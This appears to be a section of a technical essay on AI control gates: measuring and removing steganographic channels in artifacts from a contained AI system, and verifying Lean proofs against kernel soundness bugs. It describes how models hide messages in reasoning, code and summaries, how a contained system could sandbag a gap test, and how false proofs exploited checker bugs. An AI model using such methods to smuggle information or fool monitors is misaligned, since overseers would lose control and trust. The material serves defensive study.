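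An advantage of entropy is that people can calculate it from a model's probabilities. In tests by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, a speech-generating model had an average entropy of 0.35 bits per token (one unit of the model's output). A choice among 40 equally likely tokens has an entropy of 5.32 bits. Over 1,000 tokens, the cap on hidden information is 350 bits in the first case and 5,320 bits in the second. Operators can lower the cap by asking for more predictable output. They can also replay the model with the same random choices to help confirm that the output is what the model would ordinarily have produced.

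Language models vary greatly in how well they use the available room. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* when they told three commercial models to hide messages in a total of 7,200 texts. In 168 of the texts, the message was present but the model assigned to read it failed to recover it, so a test that counts only recovered messages can underestimate how much a sender has hidden.

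### The steganographic gap

A hidden message is usually meant to help its receiver do something. A gate can therefore test whether an artifact helps one reader more than another, even if the artifact looks ordinary. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this difference, called the steganographic gap. It compares how much the artifact helps the receiver with how much it helps a "sentinel", a trusted outsider who has similar abilities but does not know how to read the hidden content.

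Unlike Cachin's definition, the measure doesn't need a description of ordinary content. Such a description would be hard to get for the text in which a language model reasons before it answers. Each model reasons in its own way, and to collect a sample of innocent reasoning for comparison, researchers would already need to know which texts contain something hidden.

The auditor begins by choosing a task with known correct answers Y. Both readers get the same background information X and then also the artifact Z. Let U(Y|X) be the best average score that a reader can reach from the background alone, and U(Y|X,Z) the best score with the artifact as well. The artifact's value to that reader is the improvement,

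I = U(Y|X,Z) − U(Y|X).

Writing I_rec for the receiver's improvement and I_out for the outsider's, the gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_out,

and the normalised gap, defined when the receiver gains something, is

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_out / I_rec.

Suppose both readers answer 50 per cent of the questions correctly without the artifact. With it, the receiver's accuracy rises by 30 points to 80 per cent, and the outsider's by 10 points to 60 per cent. The gap is 20 points, and the normalised gap is 20/30, or two thirds, so the outsider cannot use two thirds of the help the artifact gives the receiver.

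The task can be to detect a hidden message. In the earlier example of two wordings, a receiver who always recognises a message improves from 50 to 100 per cent, while the best outsider improves from 50 to 55, so the normalised gap is 0.9. With perfectly secure hiding, the outsider would not improve and the gap would be 1. Anwar and colleagues proved that this relationship with the classical theory holds in general.

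The gap measures how useful the hidden information is, so a count of bits is still needed. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision, as with the loan default in Schroeder de Witt's argument about strategic confinement. Thousands of hidden bits produce no gap if they are irrelevant to the task, so the gap would usually not reveal a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text.

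### Measured gaps

Current language models show only early signs of an ability to hide their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues created the hidden content themselves. In most of their experiments, the same model wrote the reasoning and then used it to answer, so it was both sender and receiver.

In the simplest test, the model Qwen2.5-14B reasoned about school mathematics problems. The receiver saw the reasoning as written, while the outsider, a copy of the same model, saw it with some words in cipher. The gap was about zero when no words were in cipher. When half were, the reasoning improved the receiver's accuracy by 58.8 points and the outsider's by 34.9, a normalised gap of 0.41. With 90 per cent in cipher, the reasoning did not improve the outsider's accuracy, and the normalised gap reached 1.

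In the next test, which was closer to real hiding, the researchers trained models to track a series of coin flips using private codewords for heads and tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the outsider knew none of the receiver's four codewords and 0.29 when it knew two. But in another pairing where the outsider also lacked two codewords, the gap was 0.70. Counting the secrets an outsider lacks is therefore a poor substitute for testing what the outsider can do.

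In a third test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher while writing programs with a backdoor. Both readers had to work out from the reasoning which input would set off the backdoor. With GPT-5 as the outsider, the normalised gap rose from about 0.32 after 2,000 training examples to 1 after 6,000. But the receiver itself had become much worse at the task by then, so the last figure is less alarming than it looks. The receiver's improvement from the reasoning fell from 86.7 points after 5,000 examples to 23.5 after 6,000. An auditor therefore needs the gap in points as well as the normalised gap.

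The researchers also tried to reduce the gap. Giving the outsider more time to think about the coin-flip reasoning helped it work out the codewords more often. Training a second model to paraphrase the reasoning was more effective. This model was rewarded for shrinking the gap and penalized for changing the receiver's answer. The researchers compared it with a paraphraser trained without that reward.

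| Treatment of the reasoning | Receiver's improvement | Outsider's improvement | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 points | 3.5 points | 0.931 |
| Paraphraser without the gap reward | 51.2 points | 4.5 points | 0.912 |
| Paraphraser with the gap reward | 51.1 points | 48.0 points | 0.061 |

The successful paraphraser put the hidden content into words that the outsider could understand, rather than deleting it. This is useful for a gate meant to find out what an artifact contains. But the researchers had both the receiver and a suitable outsider available for training. If the receiver is unknown, the gate's operators could not train a paraphraser in this way.

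Ordinary paraphrasing did much worse in a test with loan applications. In this artificial dataset, an applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, which could be predicted from the financial facts alone about 70 per cent of the time. Anwar and colleagues trained models to write summaries that secretly revealed the nationality in one of six ways. Two used formatting, two used wording and two used meaning, such as a favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts. The trained receivers always made the correct decision from the summaries, while the outsider was right between 48 and 74 per cent of the time, giving the receivers a lead of 27 to 52 percentage points.

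A mild paraphraser completely removed only one of the six kinds of hidden content, and the receiver was still at least 84 per cent accurate with the other five. A more aggressive paraphraser disrupted all four kinds based on formatting and wording, but the receiver was still 95 and 100 per cent accurate with the two based on meaning. This paraphraser also damaged relevant facts in 12 to 24 per cent of the summaries, depending on the kind of hidden content. In one case it changed an applicant's annual expenses to monthly expenses of the same amount, making them 12 times as high. The researchers had planted these hiding methods, and methods that a model develops by itself may be easier to disrupt. The results are still a good reason for a gate to measure the gap again after rewriting an artifact.

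### Choosing the outsider and the task

A poor choice of outsider can make the gap too large, too small or negative. When a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, was the outsider in the mathematics test and read the reasoning without any cipher, it gained 77.9 points and the receiver gained 58.8, a gap of −19.1 points. The smaller model had more to gain because it could solve few of the problems unaided. A gap that far below zero could mask a fair amount of hidden content.

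A stronger model is not always a better outsider either. In the backdoor test after 5,000 training examples, the gap was 56.3 points with GPT-5 as the outsider but 9 points with an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1, the model the researchers had used to make the receiver. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share habits that help them read each other's cipher, or that the newer models may have stricter safeguards. A sensible auditor would try several outsiders. If the gap persists with all of them, hidden content becomes a more likely explanation than a difference in ability.

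The outsider may also perform below its real ability. In the loan test, one formatting method produced summaries in an unfamiliar style, and the outsider made the correct decision only 47.8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 65.2 per cent when the researchers asked it to first rewrite each summary in its own style, so about 17 points of the original gap came from poor testing rather than hidden content.

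The choice of task matters just as much. In another experiment with mathematics problems, the cipher changed words but left numbers readable, and the researchers inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the reasoning. With every word in cipher, the gap was 44.8 points when the task was to say whether the reasoning contained such a remark, but only 0.7 points when it was to solve the problem, so an auditor who used only the problem-solving task would have found almost nothing.

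Testing more tasks helps, but it cannot prove that an artifact hides nothing. Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden content produces no gap on any of them but does produce one on another task. They also proved that hidden content can be useless to the receiver until the receiver learns some further fact. A test without that fact finds no gap, although one may appear after release. The fact could be as simple as whether the test is over.

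A zero gap also doesn't mean that an artifact is harmless. In a different version of the loan test, a model learned to write negative summaries about one nationality and positive ones about another. Both the receiver and the outsider reached about 88 per cent accuracy with these summaries, well above the 70 per cent possible from the finances alone. The outsider benefited more than the receiver, so there was no positive gap. Any capable reader could pick up this bias, and the measure covers only information that some readers can use and others can't. For the same reason, the measure is of little use against a program with a backdoor, since a computer can run the program without knowing any secret.

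For a gate, the largest obstacle is that the real receiver may be unknown or out of reach. The auditor has to give the same artifact to the receiver and an outsider, observe their responses safely and see the effects before the test ends. This is fairly easy with a model's reasoning, where the contained system can play the receiver, but much harder with a file intended for an unidentified accomplice. A contained system that plays the receiver could also do badly on purpose to reduce the gap between them. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is difficult to do convincingly if the system doesn't know which outsiders the auditor will compare it with.

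### The thresholds of 1985

An estimate of hidden capacity does not tell a gate how much is too much. The US Department of Defense (1985) gave some figures in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for judging computers that handled classified information. The figures applied to covert channels between programs on the same machine:

- The standard described more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally displayed it.
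- A maximum below 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings.
- Where possible, a system was supposed to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that its administrators could detect a serious leak and act on it.

The standard's figures were practical compromises, because slow covert channels were deeply embedded in the design of shared computers and narrowing them often slowed the machines for legitimate users. The standard did not derive the figures from the harm that a given number of bits could do.

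The thresholds are also rates, which suit a computer that runs continuously but not a finished file. An artifact delivers all its hidden content at once, so a gate needs a limit on the total number of bits. At 1 bit per second, a channel can pass 86,400 bits in a day. It would need less than 17 minutes to pass the 1,000 bits that the 10,000-line program could carry, and less than 39 hours to pass the 140,000 bits in the role-play game that ended with the AI player's release.

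## Removing free choices from an artifact

A gate can reduce the amount of hidden information an artifact can carry by rewriting the artifact before releasing it. Suppose a program has 20 functions that work equally well in any order. They have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible orders, so the order alone can carry log2 20!, or about 61, bits. If the gate sorts the functions by a fixed rule, only one order is possible, so the order carries no information.

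The rule must not depend on anything else that the contained AI system is free to choose. Alphabetical order fails if the system named the functions, because it could pick names that sort into any order. The order in which the specification lists the functions would be safe.

Sorting is a simple way to put an artifact into canonical form. If the gate would accept N artifacts but rewrites them into only M different results, the limit on hidden information falls from log2 N to log2 M bits. For example, if a formatting tool settles 22 of a program's 30 independent two-way choices, 2^8 = 256 versions remain and the limit falls from 30 bits to 8.

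The gate can also shuffle the 20 functions at random. A thorough shuffle removes all 61 bits, because the released order no longer depends on the one the system chose. Swapping only two functions picked at random leaves more than 53 bits, because there are 190 possible swaps and so the swap can remove at most log2 190, or about 7.6 bits.

How much the gate can change depends on what the receiver needs. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for this. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed active wardens for network traffic, describes it as a level of fidelity that users still find acceptable but destroys covert communication. The work focused on internet protocols, whose rules define what each part of a message means, rather than on images, where acceptable quality is a matter of opinion. Programs and formal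 proofs are more like protocols in this respect, and prose is more like images.

### Stripping, formatting and renaming

The mildest cleaning removes parts the artifact doesn't need, such as comments, metadata and invisible text. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a working example for scientific manuscripts. Software deletes white text on a white background, text of size zero, zero-width characters and embedded scripts. It then produces a plain-text version and a log of what it removed. Editors keep the log for audits but never show it to reviewers. If a page's hidden text layer doesn't match its visible content, the software flags the file for human inspection, because the mismatch may indicate tampering.

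Stripping out material the receiver doesn't need does little harm, but people often skip it. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) examined 39,664 PDF files published by security agencies and found that only 8 per cent had been cleaned to the highest of the paper's three levels. Even thorough stripping leaves all the free choices in the visible content untouched.

Much of the evidence on cleaning code comes from research on watermarks, which are small hidden marks that identify who or what wrote a file. Researchers test a watermark by trying to remove it without breaking the program, and a gate would have to remove hidden information under the same constraint. The comparison is imperfect because a smuggler might want many bits to survive, not just the few that a watermark needs.

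*PromptMark* (2026) describes a watermark that survives comment removal because it is spread across the names in the program, though systematic renaming or large-scale restructuring can disrupt it. *MATRIX* (2026) found that a standard formatting tool defeated an older watermark that relied partly on layout, and that renaming variables defeated another. Its own proposed watermark held up well against both renaming and rule-based restructuring.

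Canonical formatting and naming don't change a program's structure or how it runs, although meaningless names make it harder for people to read. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs by 20 language models and trained classifiers to tell which model had written each one. Their own classifier was right 86 per cent of the time on the original programs and 84 per cent after a tool had systematically shortened the names, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Removing comments and layout had a similarly small effect.

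Identifying one model out of 20 reveals at most 4.3 bits, and nobody had hidden anything in these programs. But the classifiers could only have succeeded if the programs still differed a great deal after cleaning. Tihanyi and colleagues attribute the classifiers' success to structure and data flow, meaning how values pass from one part of a program to another.

A gate that cleans each file separately can also miss choices about how the files fit together. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) tested a 64-bit mark carried in how a software project is organised rather than in the text of its files. Renaming every local variable, inserting unused code and several other edits destroyed no bits in any trial on three large projects. The paper did not test renaming the files or their main functions, which might have done more damage.

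### Rebuilding files and re-encoding images

Companies that move files between secure and less secure networks use a method called content disarm and reconstruction. According to Nexor's *Content Disarm and Reconstruction*, the software checks that a file is of the type it appears to be, then breaks it into its basic components. It removes components that are not on an approved list and builds a new file from the rest. Most customers want protection from incoming files, but Nexor says the method can also keep sensitive data out of outgoing files.

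*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) studies files that are valid in two formats at once, such as a picture that is also a program. It presents ImSan, a simple tool for removing free choices from an image file. ImSan opens the picture and writes only the displayed image to a new file, leaving out metadata and anything stored before, after or between the image data. Because the picture looks the same, a message hidden in its pixels can survive, especially if the new file stores every pixel exactly.

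Removing a message hidden in an image's pixels requires changing those pixels. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) tested whether text hidden in images survives the kinds of processing a social media platform might apply. Resizing, stronger JPEG compression and storing colour at a lower resolution each reduced the rate of exact recovery to zero for every hiding method tested. When the hidden content was a picture, resizing left the recovered picture with a typical error of a third to a half of the full brightness range for several methods.

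A channel can still carry information when no message is recovered exactly. If 1 per cent of the bits in a 1,000-bit message flip at random, the message almost never arrives intact, but the channel keeps about 92 per cent of its capacity for a sender who adds enough redundancy. The processing in *Stego Battlefield* also raised the share of wrong bits substantially, so it probably did more damage than in this example. A gate should still measure the share of wrong bits rather than count failed messages.

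Stronger methods regenerate the image with an AI model. Frants and Agaian (2025), in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, propose cleaning every image that passes through a gateway, because detectors may miss new hiding methods. Their software adds noise to the image, makes a small change chosen to disrupt decoding, and then removes the noise with an existing image model. Against Pulsar, a recent method that hides messages while a model is generating an image, this reduced the receiver's success rate to nearly zero with little visible change. Ordinary resizing and recompression often disrupted decoding less or damaged the picture. However, the software targets decoders that work in roughly the same way as the image model, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds.

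A sender can try to make a hidden message harder to remove, but this may also make the changes to the artifact more visible. *BrushOff* (2026) studies whether repainting a picture from brush strokes removes hidden marks. It tested two kinds of mark, each in a fainter and a stronger version, and the stronger versions altered the paintings visibly more. One of the fainter marks was detectable in only 60 of 100 paintings even before anyone tried to remove it. Still, Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive a warden who may make only limited changes, so light noise is not a reliable defence against a sender who has prepared for it.

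Regenerating an image also preserves what it depicts, so a message carried by the depicted content survives. In a small experiment in *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025), the message was which of four places a box was in. The researchers had a model find the box, erase it and draw a new one somewhere else. The receiver then read the position correctly 0 per cent of the time.

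That result still leaves some information, because the receiver would have been right 25 per cent of the time by guessing. A receiver who knows that the gate always moves the box can rule out the place where it now appears. If all four places were equally likely at first, the receiver gains log2 4 − log2 3, or about 0.4 bits. If the gate instead chose among all four places at random, including the original one, the receiver would learn nothing about where the box was. Either way, the gate has changed what the picture shows, which is acceptable only if nobody needs to know the box's original place.

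### Paraphrase by a separate model

A separate language model can rewrite an artifact more thoroughly than a formatting tool. With prose, it is hard to rewrite enough to remove hidden information without changing the facts. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the aggressive paraphraser removed more of the hidden content than the mild one, but it also rewrote far more of the text. In its paraphrases, 68 to 84 per cent of the two-word sequences were new, compared with 27 to 54 per cent in the mild ones.

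The mild paraphraser preserved the facts in 97 per cent of the summaries that the researchers checked, but the aggressive one did more damage. It made exact sums vague and changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half" and "full-time" to "permanent". The researchers gave a loan-decision model 2,000 summaries with no hidden content, before and after aggressive paraphrasing. The model's accuracy rose from 71 to 74 per cent on applications that should have been accepted, but fell from 67 to 59 per cent on those that should have been rejected. The paraphrasing had made high expenses and other reasons for rejection less clear. This drop is harder to see in overall accuracy, which fell by only 3 points.

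Code is easier to paraphrase safely in one respect, because the gate can run tests on the result. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) found that rewriting programs without changing their behaviour made watermarks based on short sequences of text almost undetectable. Its main measure of quality was whether the programs still ran correctly, and it did not establish whether they had become slower or harder to maintain.

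Watermarks designed to survive rewriting are harder to remove. *SWaRL* (2026) had two other language models restructure marked programs. It scored detection by the chance that the detector ranks a marked program above an unmarked one, where 50 per cent is guesswork. After one model's rewriting, this score fell by only 3 per cent on one set of programming problems and 9 per cent on another. But both rewriters were small, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have removed more of the watermark.

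Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCoMark*, used stronger rewriters. They hid 4-bit marks in short Python programs, had five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite the programs, and counted only rewrites that still passed the tests. Their detector, trained on rewritten code, read 75.3 per cent of the bits correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If errors are independent and affect zeros and ones equally, each hidden bit can carry at most about 0.19 bits of information, so the sender would need about five times as many programs to deliver the same message.

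The instructions to the rewriter strongly affected how much of the mark survived. Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts on an early version of their mark. The detector read 79 per cent of the bits correctly after the prompt that asked for small local changes, but 64 per cent after the one that encouraged changes to names, loops, intermediate steps and the way results are returned. The capacity per hidden bit fell from about 0.27 to 0.05 between the two. The choice of model mattered too, with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash disrupting the marks more than GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Operators of a gate that relies on paraphrase should therefore request extensive changes and test several rewriters, although a mark they don't know about may survive better than the ones they tested.

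### Rebuilding from a short description

The most drastic option is to release nothing that the contained system wrote. The gate extracts a short description of the artifact, and a separate author who sees only the description writes a new one. If S is the secret, D the description and Y the new artifact, then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;D) ≤ H(D),

because the author cannot pass on information that the description does not contain. A description of at most K bits therefore limits the receiver to K bits on average, however long the new artifact is. At roughly 10 bits per word, a 200-word description of a program could carry about 2,000 bits, compared with a ceiling of 80,000 for a file of 10,000 bytes. A form with fixed answers would carry far less.

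This limit holds even if nobody understands how the system hides information, which is a large advantage over paraphrase. The drawback is that details are lost, as happened when Jacob and colleagues reduced bug reports to fixed categories. The method suits artifacts whose value lies in one idea that a competent author can work out again, such as the main step of a proof. It is less suitable for a program whose value lies in thousands of details, because a description that included them all would not be short.

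### Reverse firewalls

Cryptographers have worked out the most rigorous version of cleaning, for messages such as signatures and encrypted text. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, consider a user, Alice, whose computer may have been tampered with to leak her secrets. A reverse firewall is a machine between her computer and the outside world that can alter the messages passing in either direction. It has to meet three requirements:

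- If Alice's computer works properly, the firewall doesn't stop the exchange from working.
- However her computer behaves, the exchange remains as secure as it would be with a properly working computer.
- However her computer behaves, it cannot leak information to the outside world through the firewall.

The firewall typically does this by re-randomising. Many cryptographic messages have a large number of equally valid forms, and the sender's computer normally picks one at random. A tampered computer can instead pick a form that encodes a secret. The firewall replaces that form with another valid one chosen at random, just as the gate in the earlier example shuffled the functions. *True2F* (2018) applies the idea to the small security keys that people use to log in to websites, with the user's browser as the firewall. The browser and the key produce each signature together, and the browser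 then picks at random between two valid forms of the signature. The process reveals nothing to the browser except a valid signature.

The alternative is to design messages that have only one valid form. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz cite earlier work by Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, who recommended encryption in which each message has a single possible ciphertext, so that a tampered program has no "freedom of choice". This is another use of canonical form, but it isn't always possible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that cleans the network traffic of a group of AI computers. Some fields have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess them might take over a connection. The device therefore fills them with random-looking numbers prepared before the traffic arrives. It also changes the timing of the traffic,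 which could still carry information.

Later research on reverse firewalls covers more complicated exchanges. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls for Interactive Proof Systems* (Ganesh, Magri and Venturi, 2020) examines how someone can prove a statement through an untrusted computer without revealing the secret behind the proof. *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) deals with secure messaging.

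These guarantees depend on mathematical structure that most artifacts lack. A firewall can pick a random valid signature because cryptographers know exactly which signatures are valid, but nobody knows how to pick at random from all the programs that do the same job. A gate can re-randomise parts of a program, such as the order of its functions, but that gives no comparable guarantee for the whole program.

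### Choices of form and choices of substance

Cleaning can remove choices of form, such as names, layout and the order of independent functions, but not choices of substance, such as the algorithm a program uses or the lemmas (intermediate results) on which a proof relies. If eight sorting algorithms would all be acceptable, the system's choice among them can carry 3 bits even if the code is perfectly formatted.

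Anwar and colleagues point out that a paraphraser that preserves a text's meaning must also preserve any message contained in that meaning. They expect mathematical reasoning to offer fewer ways to hide such a message than loan summaries do, but still some, since even the choice of which approach to try first can be a signal.

The line between form and substance depends on what the receiver needs. Two programs that sort a list by different methods are equivalent to someone who wants only the sorted list, but not to someone who cares about speed. If the gate treats more artifacts as equivalent, it removes more choices, but the receiver loses whatever distinguished those artifacts. At the extreme, the gate treats all valid proofs of a theorem as equivalent and releases only the fact that one exists, as with the theorem oracle.

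Cleaning also does little to change the effects of using an artifact. A backdoor is part of a program's behaviour, so a rewriter that preserves the behaviour also preserves the backdoor. Paraphrasing a dataset may likewise leave intact the traits a model would pick up from it.

### Trust in the rewriting tool

A rewriting tool reads the whole artifact and produces the version the receiver gets, so the operators have to trust it. That trust matters most when the tool is a language model. A paraphraser takes the choice of words away from the contained system but makes new choices of its own, and could use them to hide a message. It might also follow instructions hidden in the text it is rewriting. Using another copy of the contained system as the paraphraser would leave the choice of words with the same untrusted model.

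A formatting tool that follows fixed rules is easier to trust, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Operators can run separately built copies and compare the results, much as reproducible builds let different people check that a program came from its published source. But even a conventional tool can have flaws. Everfox, a security company, warns that a checker complex enough to examine PDF files in detail may be vulnerable to attack through a malformed file.

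One response is to separate the conversion of a file from the final check. According to Glasswall, which sells file-cleaning software, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends converting complex files into simple formats that are easy to verify. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a system in which software converts the file and separate hardware checks the result before it crosses to the other network. The checker can be much simpler than the converter. It can confirm that a file obeys the rules of the simple format, but it can't rule out that the converter hid information in the choices those rules allow. A narrower format reduces this problem because it allows fewer choices.

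Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz reduce the need for trust in another way. Their firewall shares no secrets with Alice, and she can chain several together. The exchange is secure if at least one of them works correctly, or if her own computer does. A gate could likewise use several rewriters from different suppliers, but without the same guarantee, because the last rewriter still determines the final wording. Each added rewriter could also damage the content.

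## Checking a proof

A formal proof is unusual among artifacts because a computer can check every step of it. Mathematicians write formal proofs with a proof assistant, a program whose precise language leaves no step to the reader's judgement. At a gate, the operators write and approve a formal statement of the theorem as the specification, and the contained AI system supplies the proof. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the permitted axioms and results it has already checked.

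For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2j and 2k. Their sum is 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is twice a whole number. The kernel checks that each step follows an allowed rule, regardless of who found the proof or why. A dishonest author can pass off a false theorem only if the kernel, the software around it or the statement contains a mistake.

Much of the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 relies on a proof assistant called Lean and on Mathlib, its library of human-checked mathematics. According to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three of the manuscripts, none of which came with Lean code, over a sign error.

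On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have read it in that time, and a gate that receives a very long proof from an untrusted author must also judge it without anyone having read it.

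### Comparator, step by step

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. The ordinary checks aren't designed for such proofs. A double tick beside a theorem means that the kernel has accepted it, but the tick appears even if the theorem depends on an earlier result with a gap in its proof. A separate command exposes such gaps by listing the axioms the theorem depends on. Another tool replays the stored proofs through the kernel.

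A malicious author can defeat all of these because a Lean file is also a program. It can run its own code while Lean builds it, and that code could change how Lean interprets the theorem or take over the machine. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called Comparator, which works in five steps:

1. On a trusted machine, the operators write the theorem's statement in a file called the challenge. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, they also list the theorems to check and the axioms that the proof may use.
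2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, so that any code in it cannot reach the rest of the machine.
3. It exports the result as a data file of definitions, statements and proofs. The file is inert, meaning that nothing in it runs.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks the file's format and replays the proofs through the kernel.
5. It checks that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge.

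If the contained system proves an easier theorem and gives it the right name, the proof fails at the last step.

According to the Lean Language Reference, the operators still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of that logic, Comparator's own code, the sandbox, and the statement in the challenge file.

Lean's logic is probably the safest item on this list. Earlier work showed that it is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent together with an extra assumption, that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) goes further and proves that Lean's logic and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore be a serious problem for set theorists too. The kernel and the statement have caused more trouble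 in practice.

### The soundness bugs of July and August 2026

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to prove anything, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. The developers of Lean 4 added features to the kernel to make it faster, and these introduced some bugs.

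On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof had no visible gaps and the kernel accepted it, but it relied on a bug in how the kernel handled certain definitions.

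de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives the timetable. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later. De Moura, who created Lean, describes the bug as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in the logic. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the corrected version came out the same day, and the bug worked even against Comparator.

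A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, also accepted Kumar's disproof. That copy had a different bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before the Lean report, and the disproof exploited both bugs. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, since the disproof needed two separate mistakes, but that users must keep every kernel up to date.

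The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. In the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) covers one from the week before, and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) covers the August fixes.

| Fix released | Fault | Comparator with Lean's own kernel | Independent kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol | Safe | Not stated |
| 28 July | Kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof | Fooled | nanoda did not share it, but lean4lean did |
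| 21 August | Kernel bug in recognising which expressions are propositions | Not stated | nanoda shared it, but lean4lean probably did not |
| 21 August | Kernel bug in reusing earlier comparisons | Not stated | nanoda caught it |
| 21 August | Memory fault in the software that runs the kernel | Not stated | nanoda was safe |

Nanoda reads exported proofs, so the false proofs behind the first two August bugs had evidently been exported intact. Comparator would probably have accepted them if it had used only Lean's own kernel. The memory fault mattered only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, but anyone checking a very large proof is likely to use such a machine.

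The Collatz bug is the only one with a published time from report to fix. The release notes give dates for the other fixes but not for the bug reports. On 1 August, de Moura mentioned a further tightening of the kernel code behind the Collatz bug. That change reached users on 21 August, so even a fast-moving project can take weeks to release a less urgent change.

Faults outside Lean's kernel can also produce false ticks. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's ticks beside it. The fault was in a part of Lean that handles text, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The security company had found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

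AI models helped to find many of these faults. That is useful when the faults are reported, but a contained system with similar abilities could find another and not report it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked to. He works on Lean and followed the bugs closely, so his observation is useful evidence about current models, though much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

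### Independent kernels and smaller kernels

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that had passed the main kernel. He compared storing full proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car everywhere, only to have the first car break down from the strain and then find that the spare doesn't work either.

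Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new kinds of data, and a mistake in any of them can make the whole system unsound. He also blames built-in features for a number of soundness bugs in Rocq, another proof assistant. In systems such as HOL Light, users derive these features from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation produces an error message rather than a false theorem. He admits that the derivations are tedious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

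Two days later de Moura reported some contrary evidence. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda had caught every one the system found. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from false proofs submitted as genuine, so Paulson's observation still stood. But the result suggests that a second kernel would stop many attacks. It would not stop them all, because nanoda shared the August bug.

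A malicious author can test false proofs against each kernel beforehand and submit only one that passes them all, so multiplying the kernels' error rates would understate the risk. If each of three kernels had an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting a false proof, the chance that all three did so would be one in a million, but only for proofs submitted at random.

Since then, Lean's developers have added kernels that have their own correctness proofs. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four additional kernels and a command that checks a proof with all of them. One of these kernels, con-leche, has a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which every accepted theorem is true. No contradiction is true in any model, so con-leche can never accept one if it runs correctly and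 set theory is consistent.

Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each step in a simpler logic as it ran, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Con-leche avoids this bookkeeping because a single proof covers every use of its checking method. It checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

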